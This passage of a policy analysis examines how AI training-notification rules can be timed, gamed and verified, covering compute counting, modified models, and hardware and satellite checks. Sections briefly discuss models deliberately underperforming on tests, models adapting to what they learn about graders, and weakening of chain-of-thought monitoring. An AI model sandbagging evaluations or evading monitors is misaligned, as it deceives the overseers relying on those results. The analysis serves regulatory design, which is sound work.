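Erben and colleagues recommend notice when the developer commits resources to pre-training. By then it can reliably estimate the computation the run will need but hasn't used most of it. It can also supply evidence, such as the number and type of chips for each phase, the efficiency it expects based on its experiments, and the shortest and longest likely duration. But a developer that wants to argue that the model poses no systemic risk can't test it yet, so it would have to rely on comparisons with existing models.

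For GPT-4.5, this would have meant notice in April or May 2024, nine or ten months before its release in February 2025. Notice at the end of training would have come about five months before release.

Some developers could give notice even earlier, because the further a planned run is above a threshold, the less precise the estimate has to be. Suppose a company expects a run to use between 40,000 and 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, the range that Epoch AI estimated for GPT-4.5. The total could vary more than fourfold, so the company can't tell whether the run will pass 10^26. But even its lowest estimate is nine times the lower threshold of 10^25. During infrastructure planning, perhaps a year before training, it could report that the run will pass that lower threshold, much as nuclear safeguards call for early notice of a plant's design.

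This sequence assumes a separate, large pre-training run. Erben and colleagues accept that post-training an existing model can skip the architectural stage and some of the experiments, which shortens the time between decision and result. For R1, Epoch AI calculates that DeepSeek could have generated all the text for the first reinforcement learning phase in seven or eight days, compared with about 55 days for V3's pre-training. A phase that short could begin and end within the two weeks that EU law allows for a notice.

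When training never stops, there is no single moment of commitment. Erben and colleagues suggest that the duty to notify should then arise when a provider commits to a training plan that it expects to pass the threshold within a set period. When one company continues training another's model, the duty would arise once the combined total is reasonably certain to pass the threshold.

### When the other answers become available

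A developer knows which training method it will use at least as early as it knows how much computation it will use. It has to choose the architecture one to three months before pre-training, and a new objective needs preparation too. According to Epoch AI, reinforcement learning for reasoning requires many experiments and high-quality tasks that take time to design and collect. OpenAI must therefore have known well before it released the preview version of o1 in September 2024 that it was training a model in an unusual way. At the design stage, though, it could not have known how well the method would work. A government notified then would have learned that the training method was changing, but not whether to expect a minor improvement or the largest advance since GPT-4.

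The developer can follow AI's share of the work continuously, because its systems record who wrote the code and who launched each experiment. But early impressions can be misleading. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, several Anthropic staff reported that it had made a major research contribution on its own. When Anthropic checked, the contributions were real but smaller than staff had thought, or different. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. If Anthropic had been required to report such contributions immediately, it would later have had to correct several notices.

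Measurements of overall speed come even later, and Anthropic stresses that its own measurement is retrospective. The acceleration it found came from the work that went into Mythos Preview, but a warning about self-improvement would need to describe what Mythos Preview was about to contribute to its successors.

A definition based on measured capability would apply latest, but it can apply before release. Anthropic saw early signs during training that Mythos Preview would be very capable. It was worried enough to hold a 24-hour alignment review, its first of that kind, before letting staff use an early version widely on 24 February 2026. It published the system card on 7 April. A rule requiring notice as soon as a checkpoint suggested a jump in capability would therefore have given at least six weeks' warning before the public announcement. That is useful, but far less than the roughly nine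 months a size rule could have given for GPT-4.5.

### Forecasting ability before training

A capability rule could match that only if developers can predict a model's abilities from its training plan. A simple forecast would have worked well for GPT-4.5. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* fitted the relationship between pre-training computation and test scores for eight of Meta's Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and came out within eight months of each other. It then extended that relationship to a model with ten times GPT-4's computation. GPT-4.5 did as well as predicted, or slightly better.

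Three of Meta's Llama 3.1 models show how such a forecast can also miss:

| Model | Computation in FLOP | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 7.2 × 10^23 | 115.5 |
| 70 billion parameters | 6.3 × 10^24 | 125.1 |
| 405 billion parameters | 3.8 × 10^25 | 127.7 |

From the smallest model to the middle one, scores rose at a rate of about 10 points for each tenfold increase in computation. At that rate, the largest model, with six times the computation of the middle one, should have scored about 133. It scored 5.3 points less, an error larger than the margin that would trigger a notice. This forecast is crude because it extends a line through only two points, and the scores of the small models are very uncertain. A developer with dozens of trial models would forecast more accurately.

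Epoch AI has tested the same relationship in reverse, by hiding the known computation of some models and estimating it from their scores. The 90 per cent range around the average error was a factor of 1.1 to 5. The estimate for Alibaba's Qwen-2 was close, at 3.4 × 10^24 operations compared with the true 3.0 × 10^24. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high, probably because the model had an unusually efficient design. A forecast of V2's abilities based on its computation would therefore have been much too low. Individual skills such as hacking are even harder to forecast, as Hobbhahn and colleagues warned.

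Epoch AI left reasoning models out of this exercise because their scores may relate to computation differently, which is a serious gap for a notification rule. Suppose a forecaster in the summer of 2024 had known that OpenAI was about to train GPT-4o further, with up to 30 per cent more computation. GPT-4o scored 129 that August. At 10 points for each tenfold increase in computation, the further training would add about one point, giving a forecast of about 130. The full version of o1 scored 142, so the forecast would have been about 12 points too low, which is most of a year's progress. o1 was also among the models considered here for which early warning would have been most valuable.

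Erben and colleagues mention one way to use such errors. A regulator could ask a developer to predict its test results from early evaluations, then compare the predictions with the actual results. A large error would show that the developer didn't understand how its model was changing, and the regulator could respond with further requirements. This would catch results that surprise the developer, but not a method the developer had already tried on small models and understood well, even if the results would surprise everyone else.

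## Which definitions can be gamed

The comparison of past runs assumed that developers apply each rule in good faith. A developer that wants to avoid sending a notice can lie about a run or hide it, which is a problem for verification. It can also game the rule by arranging or describing its work so that the wording doesn't apply. Better drafting can often prevent this.

### Gaming and honest drift

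Developers also move away from what a rule measures for ordinary engineering reasons. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5 because post-training had become so productive, and developers distil large models into small ones because small models are cheaper to run. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) stresses that AI systems change often as technology and commercial practice evolve, so operators must work out in advance which changes will bring new duties.

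An outsider sees a capable model with a small computation total in either case. The two cases can also overlap, because a developer with two equally good methods might choose the one that involves less paperwork. Erben and colleagues warn that a threshold pushes the whole field towards methods that need less computation. They also warn that each new definition rewards designs that comply only technically, as happened when chipmakers redesigned chips to fit export limits.

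An anti-avoidance clause, like those in tax law, would let a regulator treat linked runs as one if the developer had no good reason to separate them other than avoiding notification. This helps against gaming but not against drift, because a developer whose methods have drifted does have a good reason, so the regulator has to revise the definition instead. Intent is also hard to prove, so the most useful wording does not depend on the developer's motive.

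### What a computation total has to include

Suppose a developer starts from one of its own earlier models, which took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and trains it further with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Some of the new training data is text that a larger model generated privately, using 2 × 10^24 FLOP. That larger model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The developer also abandons several experimental runs, which used 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total.

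| Computation counted | Running total in FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Latest training only | 3 × 10^24 | No |
| Plus the earlier model | 9 × 10^24 | No |
| Plus generating the private training text | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Plus the abandoned runs | 1.5 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Plus the larger model's own training | 6.5 × 10^25 | Yes |

If a rule doesn't specify which computation to count, the developer can choose. The most important remedy is cumulative counting, which adds up the computation from every run that shaped the model's parameters. Without it, a developer could train a model in several stages that each stay below the threshold, much as a state can split one military exercise into several smaller ones.

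Under the European Commission's guidelines, this model would count as 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That total includes the earlier model and the private synthetic data, even text that the developer generated and then threw away. It excludes failed experiments, safety tests and the original training of a model used as a teacher in distillation. It also excludes synthetic data that anyone can access, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. The total can therefore depend on whether the developer publishes its data. Erben and colleagues would exclude all reusable synthetic data, which would put the same model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold.

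There are good reasons for most of these exclusions. Researchers learn from abandoned runs, but those runs don't change the final model, and counting them would discourage careful experiments. If the teacher's training counted, every small model that learned from a large one would have the large one's total added to its own. But excluding the teacher leaves the largest gap, since it accounts for about three quarters of all the computation in the example.

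Combining models causes a similar disagreement. Suppose a developer builds one mixture-of-experts model from ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP to train. The Commission's guidelines count the compute used to train all ten, which gives 10^26. Erben and colleagues would normally count only the largest component, 10^25, because combining models adds much less ability than the sum suggests. They accepted that a developer could hide computation this way, but saw no evidence that the practice would become common.

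Two smaller gaps have simple remedies. Computers can do some training arithmetic with whole numbers, which a threshold that counts only floating-point operations would miss, so Heim and Koessler advise drafters to write just "operations". California's threshold covers both integer and floating-point operations. The second gap is that the Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes are accurate to within 30 per cent, so a provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 operations could be using 1.04 × 10^25. A rule could require notice whenever the top of the provider's range passes the threshold.

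### Four ways to get more from less training

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four normal engineering methods that can produce a more capable model without crossing a threshold.

| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive fine-tuning of an existing model | Adds ability that a rule may not count | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training |
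| Reusing an existing model to teach a new one, as in distillation | Up to about 10 times less training computation | Cover any model whose teacher was above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold for reused models |
| Expanding a trained model by adding new parameters | 20 to 76 per cent less training computation | Lower the threshold for expanded models to between a half and a fifth of its usual level |
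| Using more computation for each answer | Roughly 100 times less training, for 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer | Convert the extra computation into an equivalent amount of training and add it to the total |

The 15 per cent figure is meant to separate ordinary fine-tuning, which typically used less than 1 per cent of the pre-training computation, from retraining in disguise. Pistillo and Villalobos took data from DeepMind's 2022 study of its Chinchilla model, where a model's error varied by about 1 per cent by chance. They therefore looked for the smallest increase in computation that would reliably reduce the error by 2 per cent. Error fell in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.15, so the increase is:

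0.98^(−1 ÷ 0.15) − 1 = 0.144, or 14.4 per cent

This calculation describes pre-training, and reinforcement learning can achieve far more with the same computation. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 13 points above GPT-4o with perhaps 1 to 30 per cent more training. If the true figure was below 15 per cent, a 15 per cent rule would not have counted the training behind one of the largest jumps on record. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention a technique that greatly improved performance with 1 per cent of the pre-training computation or less. It seems safer to count all later training of a developer's own models, starting with the first operation.

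Distillation is harder to address, because a developer could train a large teacher model, never release it, and sell only a smaller model that learned from it. New York's original clause on distilled models, since dropped, was one remedy. A duty that begins with the training run is a simpler one, because the teacher's run would require notice even if the developer never released the model. EU law may already cover some of these teacher models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the AI Act.

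Existing thresholds ignore the computation a model uses when it answers questions. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found this in the EU's rule, the revoked American order and the British proposals. A developer could therefore stay below a threshold by using less computation in training and more in answering, but this can increase the total. By Pistillo and Villalobos's rough figures, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally needs about 10^11 operations per token. If it used 10^14, it might match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, which would need only about 10^12 per token. The developer would save nearly 10^26 operations in training but use nearly 10^14 more for each token, which would cancel the saving after about 10^12 tokens. Ten million people each receiving 10,000 tokens a day would reach that total in ten days.

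A developer that used the model only for a few difficult internal tasks might never reach that point. This is a problem for a notification rule, which is partly meant to reveal secret internal use. Adding up all the computation used to run the model would not help much, since the total would mostly reflect how popular the model was. The proposed conversion avoids that problem, but Pistillo and Villalobos warn that the conversion rate varies between tasks. Testing the model at its highest setting would be more direct, but the rule would then depend partly on capability rather than only on size.

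### When continued training makes a new model

Suppose a rule counts compute cumulatively, and a small company downloads an open model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and fine-tunes it on legal documents. The company now has a model at three times the EU's threshold, even though it added very little compute itself. The rule therefore has to define when a modified model counts as new and who is responsible for it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) identifies this as unresolved in EU law, along with what counts as a model in the first place.

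Under the Commission's guidelines, whether later training creates a new model depends on who does it. Later training by the original provider never does, so a provider can't reset its total by renaming the model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the final version is explicit about this.

The same provision limits what the regulator learns later. A provider that has notified the Commission of a model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could then train it with another 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the guidelines don't appear to require a second notice. The provider must still keep assessing the model's risks. If the Commission has accepted an argument that the model poses no systemic risk, the provider must also notify it again when the facts change substantially. A rule about novelty could require a new notice each time the total doubled. In this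 example, the provider would send two more, at 2.4 × 10^25 and 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version once its own training uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original, which is 10^25 FLOP in the legal documents' example. The Commission chose a proportion because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more computation. If the original posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, and the company that modified it must send a notice.

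If a company modifying a model with systemic risk doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that used 6 × 10^24 to modify the model in the example would become a provider if the original developer had kept its figure secret, but not if the developer had published it.

The one-third figure is only an indicator of the underlying test, which is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A modification can meet one without meeting the other. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1 used between about 18 and 36 per cent as much computation as V3's pre-training. If another company had made R1 from V3, the computation it used might have stayed below a third, although R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3. The Commission acknowledges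 that few modifications may meet the criterion at present and expects the number to grow.

The guidelines also don't explain how to count successive modifications by different companies. If three companies build on one another's open models, and each adds training equal to 30 per cent of the first model's computation, together they nearly double the total, but none passes the one-third threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning "in one instance or in the aggregate". A rule could do the same by measuring all changes since the last version that required notice, although the third company would then need to know what the first two had done.

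California's SB 53 requires developers to report when they release a "substantially modified" model, but it doesn't define that phrase. The vetoed SB 1047 was more precise. It treated a covered model as new after fine-tuning that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, so a developer could have avoided that classification by staying just under either figure. SB 53 has no such threshold to stay under, but developers make the first judgement about whether a modification is substantial.

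The two approaches work better together. A law could presume that a modification is substantial if it uses more than a stated share of computation or raises a test score by a stated margin. It could also cover smaller changes that make the model more dangerous. A developer could contest the presumption, but would have to record its reasons before release.

### Judging a modified model by its behaviour

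*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes comparing what the original and modified models do. One method tests both models and compares either their abilities in different areas or their answers to individual questions. The other method, which is usually faster and cheaper, predicts the change from proxies such as the type of fine-tuning and the amount of computation and data.

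Whether a rule compares models' abilities or their answers can change the result. Suppose two models each get 70 of 100 questions right, but both are right on only 50 of them, and exactly one model is right on 40 others. A rule that compares scores would show no change, while one that compares answers would show a large one.

A behavioural test handles several of the gaps in computation rules, because it would count a small amount of fine-tuning that had a large effect and exclude a large amount that changed nothing. In an example from *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), fine-tuning cut the rate at which a model recommended urgent medical care from 29.0 to 10.8 per cent, a change that a general ability score might well miss. The EU's definition of a "substantial modification", which applies to high-risk AI systems, sets no numerical limit, so whether this change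 qualifies is a legal question.

Pacchiardi and colleagues leave the threshold to policymakers, and say there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one. They also doubt that anyone will soon be able to put reliable limits on how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour. Direct comparison therefore has to wait until at least some of the training is done. This makes it a poor way to decide whether to send a notice before a run, though it works well for deciding whether a finished model needs a further one.

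### Relabelled methods

A rule based on method is easy to game when it relies on names. If the rule required notice of "recurrent-depth models", which run the same layers several times, a developer could accurately call the same design an ordinary transformer with shared layers. People could disagree about the label in good faith, because researchers haven't agreed on what counts as a separate architecture.

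Drafters can avoid the argument by describing what the design does. For example, a rule could require notice if a model can carry out more than twice as many sequential steps between written tokens as the developer's declared baseline. That wording would cover the looped model described earlier, whatever it is called. However, the numerical threshold may need revision as designs change.

A developer can also avoid giving notice by making changes in small steps. Suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, and each update reduces that rate by a twentieth. No single update lowers the rate by more than 4.5 percentage points, but after ten updates it is about 54 per cent. A rule that required notice of any 10-point fall between consecutive versions would never apply. As with capability scores, the remedy is to compare each version with the last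 one that required notice. The rule would then apply at the third update, whether or not the developer had planned the decline.

### Nominal human approval

Definitions based on AI's share of the work usually depend on whether a person made a decision. A company can make the AI's decisions count as human ones by having someone approve whatever it proposes. The records would then show human control over every experiment, however little attention the approver gave each one.

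One remedy is to define who made a decision by what would happen if nobody acted. Under this definition, the AI has launched any experiment that starts unless someone objects. Where approval is required, the company could occasionally add proposals with known flaws and record how many the reviewers reject. If they reject only three out of 20, rather than 18, they are mostly approving proposals without reviewing them. These checks take staff time. An outside assessor should choose the flaws, because the company could make them too obvious.

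The same checks would also catch drift, when engineers gradually stop reading the proposals they approve.

### Selective tests and deliberate underperformance

A capability rule gives the developer choices that affect the result, including which tests to run, which tools to provide, how much computation to allow and which attempt to report. Suppose repeated scores for the same model vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The lowest of five attempts will be about 2.3 points below the true value on average, which uses up two thirds of a 3.5-point margin. The regulator can prevent this by choosing the tests and settings beforehand and requiring the developer to report the average of all attempts. It should also keep some questions secret.

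Deliberate underperformance is harder to prevent. A developer could train a model to do badly on particular questions, or the model could learn to do so without the developer intending it. Højmark and colleagues' experiments with o3 showed how much a model's behaviour can depend on what it has learned about its grader. A test result may therefore reflect that learning as well as the model's ability.

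Evaluators have a better chance of finding hidden ability if they can briefly train a copy of the model on the task. They can also compare the model's score with the computation the developer reported. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that do unusually well for their reported computation, since the developer may have underreported it. The same comparison could pick out models that do unusually badly. Neither result would be proof, because an efficient design could explain a high score and a failed run could explain a low one.

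### What gaming costs the developer

The next table ranks the definitions from the most to the least expensive to game, assuming that the drafters have closed the simplest gaps.

| Definition | What gaming costs | Evidence for the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Size, with cumulative counting | A weaker model, or much more computation for each answer | Experiments on how far each technique reduces training |
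| Jump in capability, with outside tests | Work to hide an ability, and the risk that evaluators recover it | Experiments showing that models respond to what they learn about graders |
| AI's share of the work | Some staff time for approvals | Mostly reasoning from how companies work |
| New method, from a list of names | Almost nothing, since the engineering can stay the same | Mostly reasoning from how researchers describe designs |

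Size ranks first in the table because a developer that actually uses less computation usually gets a less capable model. Erben and colleagues make this argument, but only for current training methods. Distillation is the main exception, since it can preserve much of a large model's ability with little computation. A size rule that counted only the latest run would rank near the bottom, because a developer could game it by dividing its training into runs differently. The wording of a rule can therefore matter as much as the choice of definition.

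The evidence is weaker than a ranking may suggest. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that their estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure these savings. There seems to be no documented case of a developer gaming a training notice, but developers have had few chances to. President Trump revoked the American order after 15 months, and the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers only on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The order of the last two definitions is a judgement, and different drafting could reverse it.

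Penalties help deter gaming if the regulator can show that a developer broke the rule. The EU could fine a provider with €20 billion in annual turnover up to €600 million. But the threat of a fine is weaker when the developer can plausibly argue that the text allows what it did, which is another reason for the law to state what counts.

Companies also have more reason to game a notification rule when the same threshold triggers other duties. If they only have to file a short form, they have little reason to redesign a model, except perhaps to protect a trade secret. The EU's threshold also triggers expensive safety duties, so a provider just above it has much more to gain from counting its compute in a way that puts it below. A legislature could reduce that incentive by setting a low threshold for a short, confidential notice and using a separate test for the other duties.

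## Which definitions an outsider can verify

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that it did three large training runs this year and reports their sizes. The regulator has to check that the sizes are correct and that there was no fourth run. The developer's records help with checking the sizes, but a developer that hides a run will leave it out of its records. To find a fourth run, the regulator needs evidence from elsewhere, such as chip sales, electricity use or employees.

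*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU's rules, the revoked American executive order and Britain's voluntary scheme all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them.

### Checking the size of a declared run

A regulator can ask for two estimates of the same run, one calculated from the model's parameters and training data (6 × N × D) and the other from the number of chips and their peak speed, running time and efficiency. The two rely on different records, so a developer that understates the run has to falsify both consistently. Suppose a developer declares a model with 400 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens of training data, which gives 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Its billing records show that 16,384 H100 chips ran for 60 days, or 5.2 million seconds. At full speed, about 10^15 operations per second each, those chips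 would have performed 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The declared figure is 40 per cent of that, in the middle of the usual efficiency range of 20 to 60 per cent, so the two estimates are consistent.

If the developer had instead declared 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the total would be 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. The same chips would have run at only 11 per cent of full speed. There could be an innocent reason, such as a long breakdown or other work on the same chips, but the regulator would have good grounds to ask why.

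Agreement between the estimates confirms only the rough scale of the computation. Any declaration between 1.7 × 10^25 and 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP would imply a normal speed for these chips, so a developer that ran them unusually efficiently could hide up to two thirds of the computation. The estimate also depends on the number format, because chips typically work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Since honest estimates can differ twofold, a small mismatch is weak evidence, but Erben and colleagues would treat one of more than tenfold as evidence that a developer has broken the rules. Such a check can't settle whether a run close to a threshold has crossed it, much as Cold War governments could not agree on whether some nuclear tests had exceeded a size limit.

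Electricity use offers a third estimate. The AI Act already requires providers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption, along with its training time and computation. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, so the chips in the example would use about 24 million kilowatt-hours in 60 days. Much higher consumption would suggest more chips or a longer run.

All these figures may still come from the developer. A cloud company can supply independent figures, because it records which chips a customer rented, how they were connected and for how long. These records give only an upper limit on the computing used in the run, since the customer may have used some of the chips for other work. They are less useful when the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group. European regulators also have limited reach, because about 75 per cent of data centres are outside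 Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud companies for the records and submit them as proof.

Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware estimate for regulation because it reveals less about the model's design. They would accept averages instead of a log for each chip. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every half hour, so complete logs would be unwieldy.

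### Finding undeclared runs

A regulator could start with know-your-customer rules, like those that banks follow, requiring cloud companies to identify anyone who rents a large amount of computing power. A cloud company could also add up each customer's chip-hours and warn the regulator as the total approached a threshold, without looking at the customer's code. But a customer can split the work among several companies, which would have to share information to notice. Ansari cites a calculation that a developer could have divided the 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP used to train BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, into 58 pieces of 10^22.

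Software can also use power use and network traffic to classify jobs as AI training or other work. In one set of tests it was right 95 per cent of the time, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Even with honest customers, it would raise many false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 jobs are training runs and the software correctly classifies about 95 per cent of each kind, it will flag nine or ten training runs and about 50 other jobs.

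Developers that own their chips don't appear in any cloud company's records. The 2023 executive order dealt with this by requiring companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100s. Chip sellers could also report large sales. For sites that nobody reports, a government would have to rely on satellites, electricity records, informants or spies.

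Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how small a site can be before these methods fail. A large data centre is recognisable in satellite images mainly by its cooling equipment. In one test, software searching such images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The next table combines their findings with the time each site would need for a run, assuming its chips work at 40 per cent of full speed.

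| H100s or equivalent | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large installations | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for such a small building | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like those on hospitals and hotels | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
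| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 10 months | 8 years | 79 years |

A training run at a single site too small for satellites to recognise would take most of a year to reach the EU's threshold and several years to reach the American one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP is much harder to police, because 1,000 chips could reach it in a month.

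Developers could also spread a run over many small sites. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about a month if splitting the work did not reduce efficiency. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters this way, across continents and over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether the method can keep up with frontier training.

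The estimates in the table also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think 100,000 would be hard to hide. They note that their 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study based on public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes focusing on tracking chips instead of searching for buildings, because only a few factories make advanced chips. This would work best for future production. Of 20.2 million AI chips already made, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. If those million chips were all as fast as H100s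 and in one cluster, they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about three days. That is an upper limit on what someone could hide, and there is no evidence that such a cluster exists.

Employees may notice violations that satellites don't detect. EU law already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, which can include a false declaration or a secret run. Whistleblowers are less likely at a very small site, where fewer people know about the work, or in a country that punishes them severely.

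### Which methods work today

Ansari rates how close 20 methods of monitoring and control are to being ready for use. The table gives the ratings for eight that could help verify a notice.

| Method | What it could show | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Which chips a customer used and for how long | Usable now |
| Inspection of data centres | How many chips are on site | Usable now |
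| Software that recognises training | Whether a job looks like AI training | Usable now with cooperative operators |
| Location checks by signal timing | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Operation counters built into chips | How much computation a chip has done | Needs research |
| Confidential computing for large runs | Whether approved code ran, without revealing secrets | Needs research |
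| Proof of training | Whether the declared process produced the model | Needs research |
| Joint cryptographic approval | Whether all the parties agreed to start a run | Speculative |

Location checks rely on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. This needs little new technology. Counting a chip's operations securely needs more. H100s already have counters that record their operations, but the owner can access them through the chip's software, and engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering. A secure version would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread.

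*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states can't yet verify each other's compliance with rules on data-centre computation, but could after about five years of serious effort. One of its schemes combines monitoring hardware in data centres with a separate computing site that both sides would have inspected and trusted. That site would check sensitive records without revealing them to the other side. The Oxford timetable looks somewhat faster than Ansari's, perhaps because some monitoring devices can be added to existing chips. Scher and Thiergart think one such device could be ready in less than two years.

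Until then, inspectors can do some of the verification. Under Scher and Thiergart's approach, a data centre would keep a register of what its chips did, and inspectors would check enough entries to show that too little chip time was left for a secret run. A site with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours a year. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million of them at 40 per cent of full speed, so inspectors would have to account for at least 92 per cent of the site's chip-hours. To rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP, they would need to account for more than 99 per cent, which would be very hard with ordinary record-keeping.

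### Checking the architecture and training objective

To verify a definition based on a run's method, an outsider has to read the code that defines the model, the configuration files that set how many times each layer runs, and the programs or instructions that grade the model's answers, then confirm that the developer used them in the run. Billing records and satellite images reveal almost nothing about method, because a looped model that reasons in internal vectors can occupy the same chips for the same time as an ordinary transformer.

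Proof of training could let an outsider confirm that a developer used only the methods it declared. The developer would save copies of the model's parameters at regular intervals and record which data it used between them. A verifier would then repeat randomly chosen segments of the run and check whether the results match the saved copies. If the developer had used an undeclared method in 5 per cent of the segments, repeating 60 of them would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If it had used the method in only 0.1 per cent, the chance would be about 6 per cent, so a short but important change to the training objective could easily escape the check.

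Developers would be reluctant to let a foreign inspector repeat any part of a run, because each part contains their most valuable secrets. Confidential computing might help. A chip would run only code that both sides had approved, in a sealed environment that neither could look into, and would report only the answer to an agreed question. Ansari notes that current versions don't support work spread over several AI chips, but a frontier run uses thousands.

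An outsider needs less access to the code to verify a rule based on a safety property. If developers must report a loss of readable reasoning, an evaluator can test how often a monitor catches the model's misbehaviour. The evaluator needs the model's full reasoning, which companies often hide from users. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

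### Checking AI's share of the work

A developer's logs can show which account wrote a piece of code, launched an experiment or approved a proposal. An evaluator can compare those logs with the cluster's own list of jobs, which makes it harder for the developer to invent a human decision afterwards. Logs can't show whether an approval was more than a formality, so the evaluator also has to talk to staff. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews to be effective for many kinds of claim. Private interviews with randomly chosen engineers would be more convincing than a meeting with people the company had picked.

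Interpreting the evidence is the hardest part. In METR's assessment of the speed-up at Anthropic, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible explanations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about which were right. More access would not necessarily resolve this, because Anthropic's own staff already had full access. Productivity studies have the same limitation, since an outsider can confirm that a survey took place and that the company reported the answers accurately, but not that the employees' guesses were right.

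METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers an Anthropic risk report, separately assesses whether the company supplied enough information, whether its reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed with the conclusion. A regulator could use a similar format to prevent companies from presenting a finding of "honest but unproven" as full confirmation.

A change in AI's role, such as permission to launch large runs by itself, is much easier to verify, because an evaluator can check the permission settings and the date they changed.

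### Checking a jump in capability

An evaluator needs to confirm that it has the right model, because a developer could supply an older version or one trained to do badly. One safeguard is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's parameters that changes if any of them changes. The developer would register the code when it saved the model, and the evaluator would recalculate it in a secure environment before the test. Matching codes show that the two files are identical, but the company could still have a stronger model elsewhere. To rule that out, the evaluator would need a complete list of internal models, and a developer could leave a model off that list just as it could leave a training run undeclared.

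Even with the right model, tests are better at showing that an ability exists than that it doesn't. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved. METR didn't have enough hard tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged that Mythos 5 was roughly in line with the existing trend, partly based on a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic.

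A rule that requires notice when a model beats the trend by a set margin would be easier to enforce against a developer whose model had clearly passed that margin than against one that denied passing it. The usual ways of bringing out hidden ability, such as removing safety filters or briefly training a copy, require more access than an ordinary customer has.

### Evaluators inside the companies

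Embedded evaluators can look for all these kinds of evidence from inside the developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety, including commercially sensitive information about computation and training. The evaluators would examine this information and share their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic says they should own no shares in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and workspace. METR publishes its results, but Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive findings.

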